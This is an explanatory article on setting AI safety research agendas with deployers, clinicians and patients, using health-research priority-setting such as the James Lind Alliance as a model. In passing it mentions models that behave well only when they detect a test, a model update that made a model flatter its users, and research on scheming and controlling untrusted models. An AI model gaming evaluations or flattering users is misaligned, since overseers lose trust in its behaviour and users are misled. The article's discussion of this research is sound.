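# Setting AI safety research agendas with input from deployers and affected stakeholders

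## What an AI safety research agenda is and who usually writes it

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems cause harm and how to prevent it. A research agenda is a published statement of which questions people should work on, sometimes in ranked order. A doctoral student might read one to find a thesis topic, and a funder might read one before deciding what to pay for. Researchers and AI developers have written most agendas by themselves. They could instead choose the questions together with the organisations that use AI systems and the people those systems affect. Few groups have tried this in AI safety, so much of the practical experience comes from health research, where patients and clinicians have helped set priorities.

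An AI safety research agenda makes a claim about which research should come first. That claim is partly technical, about whether anyone can make progress on a problem, and partly a judgement about which harms matter most, and to whom. A review, by contrast, reports what researchers already know, and a safety standard sets out what companies should do.

### Developers, deployers and affected stakeholders

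A hospital might use a note-taking assistant that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then checks and signs.

The company that made the software is the developer, meaning an organisation that builds or trains an AI model or system. There may well be two developers here, one that trained the underlying language model and another that built the note-taking product on top of it. The hospital is the deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, as a bank, a school or a public agency might. The hospital probably cannot inspect how the assistant works, but it decides which wards get it, how much training staff receive and whether anyone audits the notes. Affected stakeholders are the people whose lives, work or rights the system affects, whether or not they use it. Here they include the clinicians, the medical secretary who used to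 type the letters, and the patients, most of whom will never see the screen.

European law draws similar lines. *Article 3*, the European Commission's page of definitions from the EU's AI Act, defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. A developer that puts a system on the market is a "provider", and "affected persons" are a separate group. Yesiltuna's (2026) side-by-side comparison of the Act's versions shows that drafts also used "user" for the deployer. "Deployer" is the better word because, in ordinary speech, the user of the assistant is the doctor at the keyboard, while the hospital has authority over it.

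A doctor in solo practice who buys the assistant is both a deployer and an affected stakeholder. Someone at home who asks a chatbot about a rash is an affected stakeholder, but no deployer is involved. A hospital's management does not automatically speak for its nurses, which matters a lot when choosing who takes part in setting the agenda.

These parties could all raise good research questions about the same product, but their questions would probably differ. The developer might ask how to make the model invent fewer symptoms. The hospital might ask how many notes it has to sample each week to notice that a software update has made the notes worse. A clinician might ask whether doctors who sign forty drafts a day still read them, and a patient might ask how to get a false entry out of a medical record after three other systems have copied it. A laboratory can study the developer's question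 with a test set and a few computers, but studying the others requires access to a working hospital.

### The usual ways of making an agenda

The simplest method is for a group of authors to argue for the questions they think important. In January 2025 Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, proposed research that treats AI systems as part of the larger social arrangements around them. The subject is how people and AI interact, so one might expect deployers among the authors. The 14 authors' affiliations are universities, research institutes, nonprofits and a US government standards agency, with no hospital, bank or trade union among them. (An author list does not reveal whom the authors talked to along the way.)

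Other teams work from the literature. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026) covers five stages of risk management, from planning to mitigation. It lists the unresolved problems at each stage and identifies who is best placed to work on them, including deployers, developers, regulators, standards bodies, researchers and outside evaluators. This method is more systematic than relying on a team's own argument, but it misses problems that a hospital, for example, has noticed but nobody has written up. The paper also leaves out activities that run through every stage, including "communication and consultation", to keep the work manageable, though a later version may add them.

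A laboratory can publish its own research agenda. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, published one in May 2026 for its research arm, the Anthropic Institute. It developed the agenda with its staff and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to the long-term good of humanity. One of the agenda's four areas is "AI systems in the wild", and the institute intends to use information that only a leading AI company has. Anthropic describes the agenda as a living one and invites feedback from outsiders, but the company decides what to do with that feedback.

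Funders also write agendas, even when they call them something else. On 30 July 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched a fund for alignment research, which is work on making AI systems behave as people intend. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists the fund's priority research questions. Funding draws attention to such a list. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and announced a first 60 grantees. The fund had £27 million available in total, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The attention may fade when the funding ends, though. On its web page for *The Alignment Project*, AISI says that applications are closed and that a similar programme in 2026 is "unlikely".

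The last common method is to bring experts together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) did this in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from developers, government institutes, universities and civil society. On a smaller scale, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, surveyed specialists. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders from industry, government and civil society and then held a workshop. More than 20 participants ranked the priorities, once by importance and once by cost-effectiveness, and specialists then wrote up each item.

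Gekker and colleagues are unusually frank about a possible conflict of interest. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and auditing to AI laboratories. Irregular's researchers helped to design the interviews and the workshop, and several of the resulting recommendations could increase demand for its services. RAND, the research organisation where several other authors work, asked independent reviewers to look for features of the method that might favour such an outcome. This disclosure is useful, and the concern applies more widely, since people who choose research questions tend to have a stake in them, such as a grant, a product or an illness in the family. Bringing in deployers and patients adds new interests without removing the existing ones.

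### What companies and universities have studied

The most detailed comparison of what researchers and developers have chosen to study is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI (mostly systems that produce text) from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). Of these papers, 1,178 dealt with safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. The peer-reviewed version (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) has the same totals of 9,439 and 1,178, but relabels the 1,178 as "AI risk and reliability papers".

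To find the 1,178 papers, the team first searched titles and abstracts for about two dozen words such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" and "testing", which cut the collection roughly in half. They then used an OpenAI language model to check whether each remaining paper was about safety or reliability, and removed about two thirds of them. They also used a model to sort each paper that was left into one of eight categories, including alignment, testing and evaluation, ethics and bias, and post-deployment risks. For most of the analysis, the team split credit by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

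Company research concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, most of which concerns models before release. Work on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. Company papers were also cited more often on average. After the authorship adjustment, companies produced fewer than half as many generative AI papers as the universities but received about 120,000 citations, compared with 79,000 for the universities.

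The best-known result comes from a separate search of the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers. Strauss and colleagues looked for words that signal eight high-stakes topics and found them in 67 of 1,527 corporate papers (about 4%) and 217 of 3,578 academic papers (about 6%), again adjusted for authorship.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Share that are safety papers |
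|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Accuracy (false statements, coding errors) | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Behaviour (persuasion, flattery, addiction) | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Commercial uses (advertising, hiring) | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

The 4% is a share of all generative AI papers in the sample, including those unrelated to safety. *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary for general readers from the team's own research group, the AI Disclosures Project, wrongly treats it as a share of safety research, claiming that 96% of companies' "safety" output covers only concerns that arise before release. The share among safety papers alone is probably a good deal higher. The last column of the table implies that about 114 of 693 safety papers cover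 these topics, or about one in six for companies and universities together. This is a rough estimate, partly because one paper can match two topics. The working paper also gives two different authorship-adjusted totals for each side. With the smaller totals, the headline shares become 5% and 7%, which makes little difference.

The keywords are a bigger weakness. The medical terms are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so they could miss a paper on whether chatbots give patients safe advice. For finance, the word "financial" is enough, so a paper that merely tests a model on financial text would count. Nobody has worked out whether the keywords miss more papers than they wrongly include.

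Counting papers also misses some of the companies' safety work. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the documents that developers release to describe a model's tests and risks, and did not collect papers by hand from Meta's website. They also saw Google DeepMind's output fall steeply between 2023 and 2024, and mention reports that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons. Some relevant research never reaches the public. After an update in 2025 made one of its models flatter its users, OpenAI wrote that it had "research workstreams around issues such as mirroring and emotional reliance" which had not yet become part of its deployment process. The AI Disclosures Project rightly quotes this as evidence of neglect, but it is equally evidence of work that a count of papers misses.

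A newer count, Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026), used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, again by title and abstract, and identified 2,182 safety papers. Only 0.8% of those drew on evidence from deployed systems and 1.1% on studies of people, while 94% relied on automated metrics. These percentages are not comparable with the 4%, because they describe the kind of evidence in a paper and not its topic. The two studies also define safety differently. Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition, centred on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and classed most work on discrimination as ethics. Among the ethics papers, 4.8% used evidence from deployed systems, six times the rate for safety papers but still very low. The share therefore depends heavily on how safety is defined, but papers that examine AI systems in use seem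 to be scarce whichever definition is used.

Having only nine company papers on medicine does not by itself prove that the topic is neglected. Nine might be enough if note-taking assistants worked in hospitals exactly as they do in the laboratory, but there is good reason to think they do not. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), benchmark scores do not reliably predict how a model behaves in the real world. The report cites a medical study, covering more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong scores still gave some answers that were clinically unsafe or ambiguous.

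Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with extinction risk, and they propose giving outside researchers access to data from deployed systems. They do not propose letting deployers or the public choose the research questions. That would address a somewhat different problem, which is that the people who write agendas may not know what goes wrong in a clinic or a benefits office, or may not rank it as the people there would. Counting papers cannot show whether the rankings would differ. Finding out requires asking people such as patients and hospital staff, who might look at the whole list and ask for more alignment research.

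### The task in order

Suppose a funder wants an agenda for tools like the note-taking assistant and is thinking of drawing it up with the people concerned. It faces these decisions, roughly in this order:

1. Whether to ask at all. Consultation takes time, and on some questions a hospital or a patient may have little to add.
2. Whom to ask, about what, and how much they may decide. Hospital managers, nurses and patients are three different answers to "whom".
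3. How to collect the questions. A patient is likely to describe a bad experience, and someone has to turn that into a question a researcher could study without losing the point of it.
4. How to rank them, when one participant knows what a harm is like to live with and another knows what a research team could do about it in three years.
5. How to pay for it all, including the clinician's hours away from the ward and the patient's time, and whether the money should cover one round or a group that keeps meeting.
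6. How to follow through, which means finding someone to fund the questions at the top of the list and going back some years later to see whether anybody worked on them.

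## Reasons for and against giving deployers and affected people a say

The funder first has to decide whether to consult anyone outside research and development. Supporters of consulting them say that deployers see failures that laboratory tests miss, that people who bear a risk have a claim to influence which risks get studied, and that people are more likely to use research they helped choose. These reasons support different amounts of influence for different people.

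### Deployers see failures that laboratory tests miss

This argument has three premises:

1. Some failures appear only when people use a system in real work.
2. The people who run the system, or live with its results, notice those failures.
3. Researchers would not find out about them in any other way.

If all three hold, an agenda written without these people will leave out questions that belong in it.

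The first premise is the safest. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Gabriella Waters of the US standards agency NIST recommended testing AI systems in the real world rather than in controlled settings. Silva and Oduro give a good example of why. Several papers in their collection found that toxicity filters and alignment training, both meant to make systems safer, harm some users, especially speakers of African American English. A developer who measured only how much abuse such a filter catches could easily consider it a success.

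The second premise holds only for some failures. A doctor notices an invented symptom, but a patient whose notes are slightly worse than other patients' has nothing to compare them with. Products also have many components. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) calls for studies of how deployers, users and affected communities interpret the points where components interact, some of which they cannot observe. A hospital might notice that its notes got worse in March without knowing that a supplier had replaced the speech-recognition model. The hospital can usefully report the decline but may well get the cause wrong.

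The third premise is the weakest, because developers also learn from use. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that technology products constantly collect data about their users, so their makers may be more likely than most companies to discover harm through ordinary business. Outside researchers may never hear about it, though, because company scientists generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their allegation that the company hid research on risks to children. Meta responded that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. A hospital has its own reasons to keep quiet about bad notes, but it at least gives researchers a second source of information.

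Even if all the premises are true, they only show that researchers should ask deployers what goes wrong. A good incident-reporting scheme might collect this information just as well. Giving deployers a vote on the ranking of research priorities needs a further reason.

### People who bear a risk have a claim

In medicine, the argument is that people with a disease have a right to help decide the direction of research on it because they carry its burden (Levelink, Voigt‐Barbarowicz and Brütt, 2020, *Priorities of patients, caregivers and health‐care professionals for health research*). For AI, the argument is that choosing which risks to study protects some people sooner than others, and that people exposed to a risk they did not choose deserve some influence over which risks are studied. Patients whose hospital uses the note-taking assistant did not choose its risks, so by this argument they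 deserve influence over the research. The argument holds even if they know nothing that researchers don't and all their questions are already on the list.

Giving affected people a say requires working out who bears the risk, which is easy for one hospital and very hard for a chatbot with a billion users. Young (2025) proposes in *Participatory AI?* to begin with the people most likely to suffer harm. She worries that panels drawn from the general public dilute those people's concerns with the opinions of others who have little at stake, and that such panels tend to reason in the abstract. Her example is a set of forums in which Meta and Stanford asked thousands of participants, among other things, whether people should have romantic relationships with chatbots.

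Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) argue in *Power to the People?* that citizens in a democracy already have a right to shape the rules they live under, and that an event convened by a private body cannot replace democratic politics. This matters when the research is publicly funded, because an elected government has a better claim to speak for the wider public than twenty patients in a workshop, even though those patients have a strong claim to be heard.

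The argument is much weaker for deployers. The hospital chose the software, and its patients' claim to a say does not automatically pass to it. *It's not evidence, it's insight* reports a committee member at NICE, the body that appraises treatments for the health service in England, saying that clinicians sometimes think a symptom terribly important when patients say they have learned to live with it. In one appraisal of a psoriasis treatment, patients commented that trials often measured the percentage of skin affected, but they cared about whether the psoriasis showed. A hospital manager can therefore give excellent evidence about failures but still represent patients poorly.

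### People use research they helped to choose

Levelink and colleagues also make the practical argument that research addressing genuine problems is more likely to reach practice, so a limited budget achieves more. Similarly, Crocker, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom* that when researchers' choices differ from those of patients and clinicians, the people meant to use the findings are less likely to use them or benefit.

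The argument assumes that research helps only if someone acts on it, that people act more readily on answers to their own questions, and that deployers and affected people are the ones who would act. The first assumption is hard to dispute. The second is plausible, but both teams offer it as background to their studies and do not test it. The third depends on the question. A hospital can immediately use research on how many notes it should sample each week, but only the developer can use a method for making the model invent fewer symptoms. So the argument supports giving deployers a large say over questions whose answers they would use themselves, and little say over the rest.

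### What patients wanted and what researchers studied

This would matter little if deployers and patients wanted the research that researchers were already doing. Health researchers have checked whether this is true in medicine.

The best-known early study is *Relation between agendas of the research community and the research consumer* (Tallon and colleagues, 2000). It searched for published and unpublished studies of treatments for osteoarthritis of the knee, then used focus groups and a postal survey to ask the people this research was meant to benefit what they wanted studied. Of the studies it found, 550 (59%) were about drugs and 238 (26%) were about surgery. Of the 67 people who answered the survey, 24 (36%) ranked knee replacement as the top priority for research and 14 (21%) chose education and advice.

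The survey was small, and its most popular answer was an operation, when surgery already accounted for a quarter of the studies. Later writers therefore overstate the result when they cite it as proof that patients did not want more drug trials. A stronger sign of a mismatch between patients' priorities and the research is that one respondent in five put education and advice first, while drugs and surgery made up 85% of the studies.

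Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*, tested the idea on a wider range of illnesses, using results from the James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative that began in 2004, partly in response to Tallon's study. The Alliance organises priority setting partnerships, in which patients, carers and clinicians agree on their top ten research questions. Crowe and colleagues took the lists from the first 14 partnerships, on conditions from asthma to pressure ulcers, and found 126 mentions of treatments in 149 priorities. They compared these with the treatments in random samples of clinical trials that were registered between 2003 and 2012 and were recruiting in the UK. The percentages below come from the erratum, which corrected the original table.

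| Type of treatment | Partnerships' priorities (126 mentions) | Non-commercial trials (1,069 mentions) | Commercial trials (798 mentions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biologicals | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Education, psychological and physical therapy, exercise, services, diet, mixed and other | 59% | 32% | 3% |

Charities and public bodies paid for many of the trials in the middle column, but drugs still took up twice the share there that they had in the partnerships' lists. This is more interesting than drug companies testing drugs, which is expected.

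The true gap may be smaller than it looks. A trials registry will miss other kinds of research, which are often the best way to study how a service works. The National Elf Service's *(Mis)alliances in treatment research priorities*, a commentary on the study, calls this a critical point. The classification may also have exaggerated the gap. Crowe and colleagues put any priority that named no specific treatment under "other", which belongs to the bottom row. They did this with the question of which treatments could reduce weight gain in schizophrenia, though the answer might be a drug. The commentary also describes the researchers as members of the Alliance, which exists to fix the mismatch they were measuring.

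*Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities* compared kidney disease research from journals, trial registries and major funders with the top ten priorities of patients on or near dialysis and their caregivers. Only about 20% of clinical research addressed any of the ten. It is hard to know whether 20% is low, since nobody has said what share of a whole field's research ten questions should get. Stronger evidence of a mismatch is that four of the ten priorities received almost no attention.

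Crowe and colleagues suggest two causes besides commercial interest. One is that some questions never occur to researchers. Stephen Holgate, who chaired the UK Respiratory Research Collaborative, said that breathing exercises for asthma would never have been identified as a subject with so much support if patients and researchers had not come together. A funder then paid for a trial. The other is that some questions are awkward to study. A drug trial is usually easier to design and interpret than a trial of a psychological therapy or a new way of running a clinic.

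The second cause probably applies to AI with little change. Running a benchmark is the straightforward option in AI, and almost all of Silva and Oduro's safety papers relied on automated metrics. The commercial cause probably applies too. Alice Fabbri led a review of studies on corporate influence across several industries, and in 19 of 36 articles, industry tended to favour research on things it could sell (reported by the University of Sydney, 2018). The evidence on universities is less clear, and *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that earlier studies disagree about whether links with industry distort academic agendas.

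The arthritis figures do not apply to AI. A similar comparison for AI would need a count of the research, which Strauss and colleagues have made, and a list of priorities ranked by deployers and affected people, which is still missing. Everyone who ranked arthritis research was familiar with arthritis, whereas some of the worst AI risks have not happened to anyone. Researchers may also study drugs partly because they have promising drugs to study, so a mismatch between research and stated priorities does not show who is right.

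### Outsiders may not know what researchers can solve

A good agenda has to consider how much progress research could make on a problem as well as how serious the problem is. Judging that potential takes technical training, which most nurses and patients lack, so their rankings could direct money to research that leads nowhere. In medicine, *Public priorities for osteoporosis and fracture research* lists two similar beliefs that may make people reluctant to set priorities with patients: that researchers are best placed to choose, and that patients may draw attention away from basic science. Birhane and colleagues say that taking part is also a burden, because everyone has to learn enough to ask sensible questions.

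The best reply is to divide the work, so that patients and deployers judge how much a harm matters and researchers judge what three years and a million pounds would achieve. Outsiders can sometimes do the technical work as well. Birhane and colleagues describe Masakhane, an online community of more than 400 people from over 20 countries, which set no entry requirements and produced 46 benchmarks for machine translation, most of them from English into African languages. But those volunteers spoke the languages, which was the expertise the project most needed, and patients have no similar advantage on questions about the inside of a neural network.

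Dividing the work deals with most of the objection, but judging harm can also require technical knowledge. If the list includes models that behave well only when they detect a test, a nurse cannot judge how much that matters until someone explains it, and whoever explains it will have a lot of influence over the nurse's answer. Organisers can use more than one expert, but the nurse will still need an explanation.

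### Present users may crowd out risks that have not yet occurred

People tend to prioritize problems they have experienced. The most severe AI risks have not occurred, and research money is limited, so a vote among today's users could leave the most important research underfunded.

Some prominent scientists would keep the focus on catastrophe, including two whom Silva and Oduro quote and disagree with. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, was asked in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, told *Rolling Stone* that much smarter machines replacing humans are a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. On this view, a panel of current users is poorly suited to being in charge, since future generations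 have a great deal to lose and cannot take part.

Silva and Oduro want safety research to centre on present harm, particularly harm to Black people, which they regard as already a catastrophe. They argue that whoever defines "catastrophe" decides whose suffering counts. Of the 2,182 safety papers they examined, 11% mention harm to people or social groups, eight papers mention race, and none names a Black community. They acknowledge that this result is partly due to their narrow definition of safety, so they also checked the wording of all 254 papers focused on race, in every category. Only three described racial harm in the language of safety.

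The health evidence gives the crowding-out objection some support. Crocker and colleagues sorted 515 priorities from 51 partnerships that reported between 2016 and 2020. Of these, 63% concerned treating or managing a condition, 5.6% preventing one and 3.5% understanding biological mechanisms. Only four priorities, or 0.8%, were about finding a cure. The Alliance's original focus on treatment explains some of this, and its guidebook adopted broader wording only in November 2018. Even so, people living with an illness mostly asked how to manage it better. A funder should expect hospital staff to ask similar questions about AI.

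Defenders of participation can reply that researchers have not concentrated on catastrophe either. Silva and Oduro found only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, on keeping untrusted models under control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. The reply is weaker than these figures suggest, because they cover only conference papers, and much of the work classed as interpretability or alignment training may also be meant to prevent catastrophe.

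A funder can set aside a share of the budget for severe risks that have not yet occurred, let specialists allocate it, and ask deployers and affected people about the rest. This protects work on those risks, but someone still has to decide how large the share should be. The two sides disagree about that, and nobody has a good answer. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) recommends starting with "bridging problems" that concern both AI safety and AI ethics, which would help where such problems exist. The choice of participants could easily decide the size of the share by accident. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found that over 80% of collaborations stay within one field or the other, so an organiser who invites familiar colleagues will probably hear from only one side.

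### Firms may steer public research to their own needs

Companies that deploy AI have reason to prefer research that helps their products or shifts blame for harm to others. Giving them a say in the agenda would let them push for such research, and the public could end up paying for it.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how this can happen without fraud. A company can fund scientists who already hold convenient views, without interfering in their work. It can also pay for good research on another cause of the harm, as Coca-Cola did with sedentary lifestyles and obesity. Facebook, similarly, produced a study that attributed polarisation more to its users than to its algorithm. The second tactic would work well in an agenda exercise. The developer of the note-taking assistant might press for studies of whether doctors read their drafts properly. This is a good question that clinicians might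 ask too, but it moves attention from the software to the doctor.

Deployers have interests of their own. A hospital, for example, would benefit from a finding that light auditing is enough. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents with what 130 AI practitioners reported in a survey, ten of whom were also interviewed. The guidance recommends involving stakeholders to share power, foresee risks and allow public scrutiny, but companies did it mainly for commercial reasons such as customer value and legal compliance. The study concerns product development, and 99 of the 130 practitioners came from an online pool of research participants, so it is only indirect evidence about research agendas. It does suggest that we can infer little about a company's motives from its willingness to consult people.

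Supporters of wider input reply that companies already have plenty of influence without a seat. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites an earlier finding that a large majority of academic computer scientists had worked for or taken money from a big technology company. Adding patients, unions and public bodies could dilute that influence if they have enough votes. Funding rules also help; the James Lind Alliance, for example, does not allow commercial funding for its partnerships.

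AI safety could copy that rule to limit how far companies skew the agenda, but researchers would still depend on companies for evidence. A policy manager at a non-profit research organisation complained in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) that much of the evidence comes from companies with a business interest in making their models look robust. The same paper emphasises companies' access to large-scale data from systems in use. The rule would not give researchers another source of that data.

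### Consultation may lend legitimacy to decisions already made

An organiser can consult people and then do what it had already planned. Because the decision then looks shared, opponents find it harder to criticise, and the participants may be worse off than if nobody had consulted them.

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn against "participation-washing". They distinguish three kinds of participation: work, such as labelling images for a dataset; consultation, which is short and occasional; and justice, which means a long partnership on fair terms. A workshop to rank research questions would normally be consultation. Sloane and colleagues note that when cities require consultation workshops before approving building projects, the workshops can become performances in which experts ignore what people tell them. They still see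 a place for consultation if organisers tailor it to the setting and give marginalised groups a real part in designing it. They also want a public database of failed attempts, which would be very useful to anyone planning a participation exercise in AI safety.

Birhane and colleagues want more participation but are wary of it. Six of the seven worked at Google or DeepMind, so their criticism comes from within the industry. They note that British colonial governments ruled through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from doing so. They also quote Sherry Arnstein, who wrote in 1969 that "participation without redistribution of power is an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". They add that the benefits of participation are often gradual and hard to measure. This makes empty participation harder to expose, because organisers who have no results can claim that the benefits are intangible.

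More recent writers mostly accept the criticism and suggest how to meet it. *The Right to AI* (2025) calls for mechanisms that turn discussion into influence, so that communities help to define AI's priorities, but it concedes that technical oversight and legal accountability may limit this influence in fields such as healthcare. Some influence is possible. At the National Academies workshop, Deep Ganguli of Anthropic described how members of the public proposed and debated rules for a model's behaviour, which his team then used in training. The resulting model seemed less biased, though Ganguli said outside validation would be valuable.

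*Participatory AI* (2025), a paper on the Scandinavian tradition of designing technology with workers, reports that most participation in AI happens late, after developers have made the core decisions. Input on a research agenda avoids this problem because it comes before the research begins. But it can still leave participants without power, the problem Arnstein described, since a funder can accept the agenda and then fund something else. The best available safeguard is for the funder to announce beforehand which choices are open, and to publish afterwards what it did about each of the top questions. People deciding whether to take part still have to trust the funder to keep the second promise.

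## A complete exercise from first survey to final list

A funder that decides to consult people needs a procedure, and health research has a well-used one. The James Lind Alliance has facilitated over two hundred priority setting partnerships, according to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*. In its guidebook, the James Lind Alliance (2021) explains each step and estimates that the process takes 12 to 18 months.

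| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up | A proposal and some money | A scope and a published plan | The steering group |
| Open survey | An invitation to patients, carers and clinicians | Questions, worries and stories | Each respondent chooses what to send |
| Sorting | Raw answers | Candidate questions | An information specialist drafts, the steering group approves |
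| Evidence check | Candidate questions | Those that research has not answered | The information specialist, using rules the steering group agreed |
| Interim survey | Up to about 70 questions | A shortlist of 20 to 30 | Respondents vote, the steering group draws the line |
| Workshop | The shortlist | A ranked list with a top ten | 12 to 30 patients, carers and clinicians |
| Publication | The ranked list and the records behind it | A public top ten | The steering group |

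The partnership on congenital heart disease (heart defects that people are born with) is a good case to follow because its organisers published both their results and a candid retrospective. The results are in Drury, Herd and colleagues (2022), *Research priorities in children and adults with congenital heart disease*, and the retrospective is in Drury, Brown and colleagues (2025), *Reflections on the James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership*. People who ran the exercise wrote both papers, so nobody independent has checked their explanations of what went wrong.

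### Setting up

A James Lind Alliance partnership starts when someone wants one and finds the money for it. The Alliance then assigns an adviser, a freelance facilitator whom the partnership pays, to chair the steering group. The steering group, often about 12 patients, carers and clinicians, sets the scope, oversees each step and is responsible for the result. Companies with a commercial interest cannot take part in setting priorities. Researchers may join the steering group, but they cannot vote on the priorities unless they are also patients, carers or practising clinicians. The Alliance reasons that both groups already have other ways to influence research.

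The heart partnership's steering group had 17 members and met online from March 2021 to November 2022. It included surgeons, cardiologists, parents and adult patients, but no nurses, which Drury and colleagues call an oversight. They invited the British Heart Foundation, the main funder of heart research in the UK, but it declined because people might see a conflict of interest.

The group limited the scope to diagnosis, treatment and outcomes, and left out the causes of heart defects. It wanted questions that could become clinical trials and benefit patients within a decade. This was probably the most important decision of the exercise, and the group made it before anyone had sent in a question.

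### The open survey

The James Lind Alliance advises organisers not to ask for "research questions", because people who know little about research may feel they have nothing to offer. Patients can describe what worries them. Clinicians should recall moments in a consultation when they did not know what to do, and organisers should assure them that these doubts will stay anonymous.

The number of questions submitted varies widely. A partnership on life after stroke received 548 questions from 106 people, while one on bipolar disorder received 14,398 from 3,285. More questions are not always better, because someone has to read them all. Organisers can limit each person to three questions, as the heart partnership did, or stop collecting them once answers no longer raise new themes.

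The heart survey ran from June to October 2021 and drew 524 responses. They included 247 from parents (227 of them mothers), 133 from patients and 135 from health professionals.

The organisers tried to reach South Asian and Black families, because severe heart defects are about twice as common in these groups as in the White population. They translated the survey into Urdu, Bengali, Gujarati and Hindi, put up posters in mosques and offered free return postage. The partnership's leader gave a 20-minute live interview on the Islam Channel. Even so, of the 387 patients and family members who responded, only 17 had Asian heritage and two were Black.

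Nobody completed a translated survey. Only one person replied using the free postage, in English, and the postage and translations together cost nearly £1,000. In the week after the television interview, nobody of Asian or Black heritage responded. Only approaching families at clinic appointments seemed to help. Drury and colleagues don't report how many replies this produced, so the evidence is weak, but a request made in person at a familiar clinic is plausibly harder to ignore than a poster.

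Language was probably not the main obstacle. Drury and colleagues cite census figures showing that between 7% and 16% of people in the three largest South Asian groups cannot speak English well. The Alliance's guidebook, published three months before the survey opened, also notes that few partnerships have used translation, and suggests asking members of a community how best to reach it.

### Turning answers into candidate questions

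An information specialist gives each answer a reference number, removes answers outside the scope, groups similar ones, and drafts a candidate question for each group. This work and the evidence check typically take the specialist 20 to 30 days.

Drafting the questions involves a lot of interpretation. In a partnership on mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, bereaved relatives wrote that their family doctor had phoned regularly and that a hospice nurse was always available. These answers led to the question of whether weekly telephone support during chemotherapy reduces hospital admissions, side effects and anxiety. None of the sample answers in the guidebook mentions weekly calls or hospital admissions, so somebody added those details to make the question researchable. The James Lind Alliance accepts that this work is subjective, so it requires the steering group to review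 the wording and the specialist to keep a record linking every candidate question to the original answers.

The heart partnership received 1,373 questions and removed three duplicates and 310 that were out of scope, leaving 1,060. Steering group members worked in pairs, one clinician with one patient or parent, and over many weeks merged these into 59 candidate questions about children and pregnancy and 49 about adults.

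Merging roughly ten questions into one makes the result less specific. One merged question, which reached both final lists, is how technology can deliver personalised care, with artificial intelligence, 3D printing, genomics, stem cells and organ regeneration as examples. Researchers in any of these five fields could claim to be working on it.

The scope caused a bigger problem. The partnership stated on the survey form that it was not looking at causes, but people still sent 129 questions about them. Most came from parents, who either had not read the instruction or cared enough to ignore it. The steering group excluded all 129. Drury and colleagues now say that leaving out causes may have meant overlooking research with major benefits for future generations, and they plan a separate paper on these questions. A partnership on scoliosis, a curvature of the spine, dealt with the same problem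 by deciding to pass questions about causes to a charity that funds research on them.

### Checking what research has already answered

The information specialist next looks for systematic reviews, which are studies that collect and assess all the research on a question. A candidate question stays on the list if no reliable, up-to-date review addresses it, or if a review shows the answer is still uncertain. A single trial is not enough to remove a question. The James Lind Alliance recommends using reviews less than three years old and requires each partnership to publish how it searched.

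The heart partnership accepted reviews and clinical guidelines from the previous five years. It removed three of the 59 questions about children and two of the 49 about adults, leaving 56 and 47. It probably removed so few partly because the Cochrane Library, a leading collection of systematic reviews, held fewer than 20 on congenital heart disease.

Questions that research has already answered are still useful because they show that the answers have not reached the people who need them. A partnership on dementia sent such questions to the communications team at the Alzheimer's Society, a charity.

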